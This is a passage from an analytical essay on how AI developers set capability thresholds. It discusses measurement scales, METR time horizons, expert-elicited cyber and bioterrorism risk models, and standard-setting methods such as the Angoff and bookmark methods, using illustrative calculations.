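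The threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess of about 80% and puts the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7 times. That figure fits a logarithmic calculation, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8. The difference is small for a doubling in speed, but if progress had become ten times as fast, the logarithmic calculation would give 6.3 and the other 8.2.

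### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether fitting such a formula shows that an ability has equal units. The physicist Norman Campbell, who served on the committee that debated Stevens's loudness scale, thought that measurement needed an operation like laying two rods end to end so that their lengths add up. Nobody can combine two people's abilities in that way. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that such an operation isn't necessary. Their theory of conjoint measurement derives equal units for two factors, such as ability and difficulty, using only the order of the outcomes they produce together.

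Suppose three models attempt three sets of tasks, with these success rates:

| Model | Tasks X | Tasks Y | Tasks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The order is consistent, since A beats B and B beats C on every set, and every model scores highest on X and lowest on Z. But the spacing is inconsistent. A does better on Y than B does on X, so A's advantage over B is larger than the difficulty gap between X and Y. Similarly, B does better on Z than C does on Y, so B's advantage over C is larger than the difficulty gap between Y and Z. If the spacing were consistent, A would therefore do better on Z than C does on X, but A solves 50% of Z and C solves 60% of X.

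If success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, no numbers for the two can produce this table, whatever the shape of the curve relating the gap to success. Luce and Tukey's double cancellation condition rules out such tables, and it is one of several conditions that the data must meet.

A table that met all the conditions would be evidence of equal units, although u and d could still replace θ and b, because products can represent the same order as sums. The test applies most directly when all tasks share the same a. Epoch's formula lets a differ between benchmarks, so double cancellation can fail even if the formula fits perfectly.

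The psychologist Joel Michell argued that his field had mostly skipped this kind of test. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he accused psychologists of assuming that abilities were quantities, building instruments to measure them, and obscuring the fact that nobody had tested the assumption. In his view, researchers must establish that an ability has quantitative structure before anyone can construct a scale for it.

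In *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004), Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that item response theory does test the assumption, because a model that treats ability as a quantity makes predictions that can turn out wrong. It tests the assumption together with others, such as the shape of the curve, but they pointed out that scientists can hardly ever test one hypothesis in isolation. Conjoint measurement also has a practical weakness, because its conditions concern exact order while real success rates contain random error. A violation like the one in the table could be due to chance if each model attempted only a few dozen tasks.

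Michell answered that the spacing in an item response model comes from test-takers' errors. If people solved every task below their ability and none above it, the results would rank people and tasks but would not show how far apart they are. The model can estimate distances only because people sometimes fail tasks below their ability or solve tasks above it, and it assumes a particular formula for how often this happens.

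Data on AI models give Michell's answer some support. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A fit that treated the attempts as independent predicted about 60%. The probabilities in the fitted curve therefore reflect both which tasks suit a model and luck from one attempt to the next. If the designers had chosen more uniform tasks, the curve would probably be steeper and the estimated distances would be different.

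A poor fit can be evidence against an equal-interval scale, as Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued. But scales that make identical predictions fit the data equally well, so a good fit doesn't show how fast ability is growing.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang's 2013 paper, *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. It examined two large American surveys in which the gap in reading scores between Black and white children grew after they started school. Bond and Lang transformed the scores in ways that they considered plausible and that kept every child's rank. The growth of the gap reversed in one survey and became much smaller in the other. They concluded that all the growth up to the end of first grade probably came from decisions about the scale.

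A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed has the same weakness when it compares gains at different levels of ability. Bond and Lang later addressed this by replacing each score with the average years of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. Years of schooling have equal units, so the size of the gap no longer depended on the test publisher's scale. METR's time horizon also replaces test points with a familiar quantity, but its hours measure task length, not the real-world effects of using the model.

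### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed with a given reliability. People usually quote the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

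METR first times people doing the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe a suite of 228 software tasks in 79 families, typically with about four timed human attempts per task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR used an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

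For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time in minutes, the formula is:

ln(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(t)

This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The constant β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, the odds of success are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β. For a model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, log₂(t) = 6 and the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same model has an 80% success rate, or odds of 4, on tasks of about 13 minutes.

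The ranking of two models can depend on the chosen reliability. Suppose another model has a 50% horizon of 48 minutes but β = 1, so its success rate falls more steeply with task length. Its 80% horizon is 18 minutes. It ranks below the model with the 64-minute horizon at 50% reliability but above it at 80%, so a cutoff of 15 minutes at 80% reliability would stop this model and allow the one with the 64-minute horizon.

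METR's original method gives each model its own slope, β. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that a β shared by all models predicts held-out results better on nearly every measure. With a shared β, models rank in the same order at every reliability level, so the better predictions are some evidence that crossings like this one come mostly from noise in the estimates.

### Why equal multiples of hours are not equal steps in capability

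Human working time is a ratio scale because hours have a true zero and equal units. It is therefore meaningful to call one model's time horizon twice another's, which means that it succeeds on half of the tasks that take people twice as long. Calling that model twice as capable would also require a task's difficulty for an AI to rise in proportion to the time it takes people, but METR's formula uses the logarithm of that time.

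METR usually plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance. The choice of scale affects whether progress seems to be accelerating. If a horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours at equal time steps, the pace looks constant on a logarithmic axis. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so the pace doubles at each step.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They analysed the results of 26 AI models and replaced METR's straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for an AI, on average, than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore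 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

In the flat region, a small improvement in ability can move the horizon a long way, so whether a model crossed a cutoff there would depend heavily on how testers estimated its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's published 95% intervals. Most of these models were from the GPT-4 era, and the methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. But the line may not stay straight beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours. It could flatten again or become steep for week-long tasks.

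Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to hours. After a change of zero and unit, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on an item response scale than of the human time shown on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's figures.

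The two measures can still give different slope ratios for much the same period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40%, starting in October 2024. A developer whose threshold was 1.5 times the earlier pace would have crossed it on the index but not on the time horizon.

### Recent horizons and their uncertainty

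In METR's original data, from March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) found the same doubling time, 196 days, when it combined estimates from an expanded set of tasks with its old estimates for the earliest models. By then the best models were close to the limit of even the expanded set's range.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the figure literally, because the task set had few very long tasks and many of the human completion times were estimates. Cutoffs at 8 hours and 40 hours would both fall inside the interval.

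Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when they doubled every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, the new rate is about 1.9 times the old one.

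The update also included tasks that require judgement, and the results on these were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI cautions that its own findings of acceleration come mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

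A model's time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 22 to 62 hours, and 24 minutes for GPT-4. METR's estimates are about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 4 minutes for GPT-4. The horizon therefore grew about 94-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 on WeirdML and 180-fold on METR's tasks.

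In other fields, human time may not be a good guide to difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involved understanding videos. A time horizon for those tasks would still be expressed in hours, but it would be a poor predictor of which ones a model could do.

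### What this means for a cutoff in hours

A cutoff in hours is easier to explain than a cutoff on an index, and as long as the tasks stay the same, the measure only has to rank models correctly. But it depends on estimates of how long the tasks take people, which may be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in these human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

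The trend is more robust than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out in the ratio of a later horizon to an earlier one. It doesn't cancel when one compares a horizon with a fixed cutoff. With an error of a factor of 2.3, a model whose true horizon is 40 hours could be measured at 17 hours or at 92. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that error shifts the estimated date when models reach the cutoff by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler also mentions that if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

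Anthropic has used hours of human work as a common unit for cutoffs on different tasks. In its tests of AI research skills, a 4-fold speed-up of some training code counted as 4 to 8 hours of human work, and passing 90% of the complex tests for a new compiler counted as 40 hours. Mythos Preview sped up the training code about 52-fold on average and passed 77% of the compiler tests. Anthropic reported that the model had passed the 8-hour level on every task and the 40-hour level on two of the three, though the company no longer used these results to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

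This use of hours works only at the cutoffs. A 52-fold speed-up is 13 times the 4-fold level, but it doesn't necessarily represent 13 times as many hours of work. To compare other speed-ups in hours, Anthropic would need to know how long people take to reach many different speed-ups.

A developer may also want to convert index scores into hours, especially for models that METR hasn't tested. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since real research is messier than benchmark tasks and the companies may count hours differently from METR. But at the OpenAI ratio, an inferred horizon of 40 hours would correspond to only about 1.2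 hours of OpenAI's internal research. A 40-hour cutoff could therefore mean very different things depending on whose tasks the hours refer to.

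## Tying a score to the probability of harm

Hours of human work and points on an index describe tasks, but they don't measure the probability that anyone gets hurt. A calibrated score comes with a tested function that converts it into the probability that a particular kind of attacker completes a particular harmful task, such as a criminal group with access to the model breaking into a mid-sized company's network and encrypting its files within a month. Testing the function means comparing its probabilities with actual results. If attackers succeed about 10% of the time when the function gives 10%, and about 30% when it gives 30%, the score is calibrated for that attacker and that task. Yu and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks move to calibrated probabilities and multiply them by the severity of the harm.

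### From a score to expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. The harm that a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

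Most attacks have several steps that all have to work, so P is also a product:

P = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

The conditions matter because attackers who get through one step tend to be more skilled than those who don't, so they tend to do better on the next one. An attacker who can try several routes to the same goal needs only one to work, so the chance of success is at least as high as on the best single route.

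Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer's function gives these probabilities for a ransomware group using a model that solves 30 Cybench challenges:

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gets into the network | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Spreads unnoticed, once inside | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Encrypts the files, once it has spread | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| All three steps | 0.02 | 0.05 |

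Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $4 million. Without the model, 4 attempts succeed and cause $16 million in damage. The developer then releases the model with safeguards that keep half of the attackers from using it. Those attackers still succeed in 2% of their 100 attempts, while the other half use the model and succeed in 5% of theirs. That makes 2 + 5 = 7 successes and $28 million in damage, which is $12 million more than without the model.

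If the safeguards kept out 90% of the attackers, the same model with the same score would add only $2.4 million. A function from score to harm must therefore account for how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues do this with a multiplier, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

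The uncertainty grows with each term. Attackers who use the model cause 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $20 million, in damage. Suppose the 90% interval for each of these six numbers runs from half its value to double. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the interval for the product is about $4 million to $110 million. If the errors share a cause, such as a general tendency to underestimate criminals, all six numbers could be off by a factor of two in the same direction, and the range would be $0.3 million to $1.3 billion.

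The model's added harm is also sensitive to the baseline. If attackers without the model actually succeeded 4% of the time instead of 2%, the same model would add $4 million of harm instead of $12 million.

### Asking experts what a Cybench result means

The nonprofit SaferAI has made the most direct attempt to build such a function. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), examined one step of an attack, in which a criminal group that has already used phishing emails to get into a large company's systems must create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

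Cybersecurity experts then looked at five Cybench challenges, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder. They spent 15 minutes on each challenge, writing down an estimate, discussing it in one of two panels, and revising it.

Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered all the questions. Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding the task, which left five. These were their final estimates:

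| Hardest challenge the model solves (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarised the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve all of Cybench. But the two groups disagreed sharply. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems that isolated puzzles do not test, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

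A developer that wanted its cutoff to mark a 50% chance of success would, using group A's estimates, set it at challenges that take people between two and four hours. Under group B's estimates, no Cybench result would correspond to a 50% chance of success.

The five estimates are also less independent than they look. One member of group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after discussion. A member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted the question from how hard the challenge was to whether it resembled a real network. The experts also differed on whether "can solve" meant solving the challenge once or reliably. The study had two hours and five usable participants, so it could only show that the method was workable, which was its purpose.

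Murray and colleagues concluded that more capture-the-flag challenges would not settle the experts' disagreement, and that researchers need tests closer to real attacks. Their conclusion is stronger now that the best models solve about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, because the experts disagreed most at the high end of the scale.

### Risk models for whole attacks

SaferAI then applied the method to complete attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The researchers linked each uncertain number to results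 on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says it would be preferable to calculate risk directly from AI ability with a formula, but it relies instead on experts to estimate each number at five levels of ability, as the nuclear industry does for some of its risks.

This takes a lot of work. A single scenario, ransomware against a small business, required about 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and a reason for each. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part, and they covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented experts, and a human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

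In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the human estimates could imply an increase in harm more than ten times larger than the simulated ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also studies simulated experts, cites earlier work that found a positive bias in language models' ratings of scenarios, so simulated panels may not always err on the low side.

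The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same figure for every task.

Current AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing a long upper tail lowers an average, so part of the apparent reduction in harm comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models also assume attackers have full access to the AI, so a developer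 would still have to estimate how well its safeguards work.

Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm in dollars, starting from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves, including the effect of restricting access, and call them illustrative. The only conclusion they defend firmly is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion.

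That $1 billion is the figure in California's law, which applies it to a single incident. But about 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where many small losses add up. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, and their proposed cutoff doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts.

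For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical cutoff. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, nevertheless estimated expected deaths from epidemics caused by individuals or groups of up to five people. The estimate starts from a hypothetical trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory and helps them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. Six terms, including how many people would try and how likely a release is to start an epidemic, are then used to convert that result into expected deaths.

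Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The number of people able to make a virus would grow elevenfold, but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is reassuring, though they had seen Righetti's analysis.

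The number of people who would try to cause harm is among the most uncertain terms. Righetti estimates it at 0.3 per million per year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, with a range from 0.03 to 3. Better tests of AI models would not narrow that hundredfold range.

### Levels that stop short of harm

Some researchers have tried to make scores easier to interpret without estimating the probability of harm. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes one method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. It plots a model's success rate against task difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the rate falls to a chosen value, such as 10%. That difficulty is the model's capability level. Irregular then compares the model's levels in several skills with the combinations of levels that a given attack requires. The model counts as posing a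 risk of that attack if it meets all the requirements of any one combination.

Like a time horizon, the level depends on the chosen success rate. If a model solves 95% of easy tasks, 60% of medium ones, 12% of hard ones and 1% of expert ones, its level is just above "hard" at a 10% success rate, but between "medium" and "hard" at 50%. An attacker who can easily retry may need only the lower rate, while one who gets caught after a single mistake needs a much higher one. Irregular leaves it to future work to map levels to particular threats and risk thresholds, so its levels are not yet calibrated to harm.

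Another approach uses the human population as the outside quantity. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* defines a task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at the task and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in 10 can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 1,000 can do is at level 3. The researchers fit the base separately for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, so that the levels mean the same thing across them.

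Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers took results from five public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They gave a language model the success rate on each question and a description of the people who took it, and asked it to estimate the rate for the whole world. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best version made small errors and mostly ranked the questions in the right order of difficulty.

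This check works well for questions that many people can answer, but dangerous capabilities mostly involve skills that very few people have. A task that one person in 10,000 can do is a full level above one that one in 1,000 can do, and data from ordinary schoolchildren do little to distinguish the two. A reliable scale would still be useful for risk models. Righetti, for example, needs to know what share of people could make a virus without AI. But the scale can't show how many of the people who couldn't make one alone could do it with a model's help.

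### From a virology test to real-world help

Educational testers have long dealt with the gap between a score and the decisions people base on it. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A written driving test can be valid for checking who knows the road signs but not for deciding who can drive alone. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned this idea into a procedure in which evaluators write out each inference between the score and the decision, then look for evidence for each, especially the doubtful ones.

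AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. Several leading models outscored most of the experts, and the article warns that AI could turn amateurs into capable attackers. Inferring that risk from the score requires assuming that the score reflects skill at troubleshooting, that a model can pass this skill on to a novice, that the novice can then do the laboratory work, and that laboratory work is what holds attackers back.

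Multiple-choice questions leave little room for dispute over marking, so the score itself is fairly reliable. Free-text answers are harder to mark, and their scores may partly reflect how testers grade. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines this problem in tests of how models respond to harmful requests, by combining the prompts from five benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five.

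The evidence that models can pass on the skill is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices did much better on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI than without it. But on a long-form virology test, they scored 53% with AI and 58% without, which was not a significant difference. The long-form test was the only benchmark in the study without a clear gain.

The evidence is weakest for the assumption that a model's answers help people do laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, access to AI did not increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks, though newer models may help more.

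Even reliable help in the laboratory would cover only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that existing tests mostly cover the early ones, where information is the main barrier. If AI raised the success rate of an early stage from 30% to 90%, and the remaining stages together succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the overall chance of success would triple, but only from 0.03% to 0.09%. How serious that increase is depends on how many people attempt an attack.

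A high score on the virology test is therefore a good reason to run a trial with human participants, or to add safeguards while waiting for one, but the score alone doesn't show that novices can build a weapon with the model's help. A low score would be more informative, provided the testers had brought out the model's best performance, because a model that can't troubleshoot an experiment is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through one.

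### Outcomes too rare to check

Nobody can check probabilities of engineered epidemics against thousands of outcomes, as weather forecasters can with rainy and dry days. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.15%, Righetti's baseline, and 90.4% if it is 1%, the estimate with AI. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 350 such years to favour that figure by 20 to 1, and by then both the AI models and the defences would have changed.

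The usual reply is that people can check the intermediate steps. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 could already match such a team on the test.

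The experts were thus wrong by at least five years about something that testers could check. This is a reason to trust their judgement about AI somewhat less, though it doesn't refute the 1.5%, which was an estimate of the risk once the abilities exist, whenever that is.

Trials can check other steps. Righetti's scenario requires AI to increase the share of graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the effect of AI on completing the core tasks was between a loss of about 10 points and a gain of about 7, according to a standard calculation. The participants and tasks differed somewhat from those in Righetti's scenario, but the result is some evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of the required increase.

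Cyberattacks are common enough to provide more data, but criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, as Murray and colleagues found when they estimated their baselines. One can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. Testers can see every attempt on a simulated network, but then someone has to show that success there predicts success against real defenders.

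Checking every step separately would still not validate the whole chain. Suppose testers recruit a different group for each of three steps, and 10% succeed at each. One person in 1,000 would complete all three if success at each step is independent of the others, but one in 10 would if the people who can do one step can also do the other two. To find out which is closer to the truth, testers have to follow the same people through all the steps, which is slower and more expensive.

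### Why risk estimates should inform capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider what developers should do with such uncertain estimates. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

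Risk thresholds are useful because they concern the harm itself and can use the same unit for different dangers. Without them, a developer might set a strict capability threshold for cyberattacks and a loose one for biological weapons without realising it. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a company that must stay below a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. In the ransomware example, a company could divide the estimated harm by 64 just by choosing the lower end of the interval for each of the six numbers, and it could defend each choice separately.

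They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. It considers this level, expert judgement and principles of safe design when setting the capability threshold, and relies mainly on that threshold to decide whether to release a model.

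Suppose a regulator accepted an annual risk of 0.5% for the epidemics in Righetti's scenario. The central estimate of 1.0% is above that limit, which suggests setting the capability threshold below a 10-point gain in the share of graduates who can make a virus. But the interval runs from 0.15% to 13%, which is too wide to determine how far below, so the regulator would have to decide how cautious to be.

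Risk estimates that are too unreliable to decide a release can still help set a threshold, although Koessler and colleagues say they should not decide the threshold alone either. People can debate a threshold for months before any particular product depends on it, and revise it when a trial or an incident provides better evidence. A developer who sets a capability threshold without estimating the risk still accepts some level of risk, but nobody outside the company can see what that level is or argue with it.

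## How a cutoff is chosen

Once a developer has described a dangerous ability in words, someone still has to choose the test score that counts as reaching it. Examination boards and licensing bodies do something similar when they set a pass mark, which they call standard setting. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) uses Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose, and a passing score, which is the point on the test that represents that level. In AI safety, the capability threshold corresponds to the performance standard, and the cutoff corresponds to the passing score.

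### How testing bodies set passing scores

In the Angoff method, a panel of judges who know the field first agree on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone just good enough to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that a borderline candidate would get each test item right. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects a borderline candidate to get. The average of these sums across the panel is the recommended passing score.

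For a hacking test, the borderline candidate would be the weakest model that still has the ability described in the capability threshold. Suppose three judges rate five challenges:

| Challenge | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
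| Expected number solved | 2.90 | 3.15 | 2.50 | 2.85 |

The panel's cutoff is 2.85, so a model that solves three of the five challenges reaches it. On a test of 40 challenges with the same mix, the panel's cutoff would be 23. A model that solved 22 would fall below that cutoff but above the cutoff of 20 that judge 3 alone would have set.

Panelists usually rate the items again after seeing one another's estimates. In one of Cizek's examples, 13 judges rated ten items, and their passing scores ranged from 57% to 82%. In the second round the range narrowed to between 63% and 79%, and the average was 73.8%, or 8 items out of 10. But Cizek warns that such convergence may only mean that one person dominated the discussion.

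The method depends on judges being able to picture a borderline candidate. A 1993 National Academy of Education report on the US national school assessment called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to form such a picture and keep to it. Other measurement experts defended the method. A panel on AI would probably find it harder than teachers do to picture a borderline case, because teachers have taught many borderline students, while few people have seen a borderline dangerous model.

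The bookmark method gives judges an easier task. The organisers print the test items in a booklet from easiest to hardest, and each judge places a bookmark at the first item that a borderline candidate would have less than a 67% chance of getting right (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004, *Setting Performance Standards*). The organisers then use item response theory to convert the bookmark into a level of ability, and that level into a score.

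The 67% is a choice, and some researchers prefer 50% for the simplest item response model. In that model, a 67% chance of success requires about 0.71 units more ability than a 50% chance, so the same bookmark gives a lower cutoff if the organisers use 50% in the conversion.

The contrasting groups method starts from candidates instead of items. People who know the candidates' work sort them into competent and not competent, and the organisers then compare the groups' scores. They often set the cutoff at the score where half the candidates were judged competent.

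AI testers could do the same if they had some better but slower way to identify dangerous models. Suppose they put 100 models through a realistic simulated attack, 20 from each range of scores on a quick 40-challenge test:

| Score on the quick test | Models that complete the attack |
|---|---|
| 10–15 | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| 16–21 | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 22–27 | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| 28–33 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| 34–39 | 19 of 20 (95%) |

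A line drawn between the midpoints of these ranges crosses 50% at a score of about 28. Evidence from outside the test supports this cutoff, but it is only as reliable as the simulated attack used to sort the models.

### How much passing scores vary

Different methods often give very different passing scores. *Performance Standards* (Linn, 2003) describes a study in which separate samples of teachers used four methods to set a passing score for the same 60-item reading test. The methods gave scores of 28, 39, 43 and 48. Just over 2% of the students would have failed at the lowest score and about 29% at the highest. Scaled to Cybench's 40 challenges, those two scores would be about 19 and 32, so a model that solved 26 would be above the lower cutoff and below the higher one.

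Linn also reports a review of 32 comparisons between methods. The stricter method typically failed 2.74 times as many people as the more lenient one, and in the most extreme case almost 30 times as many.

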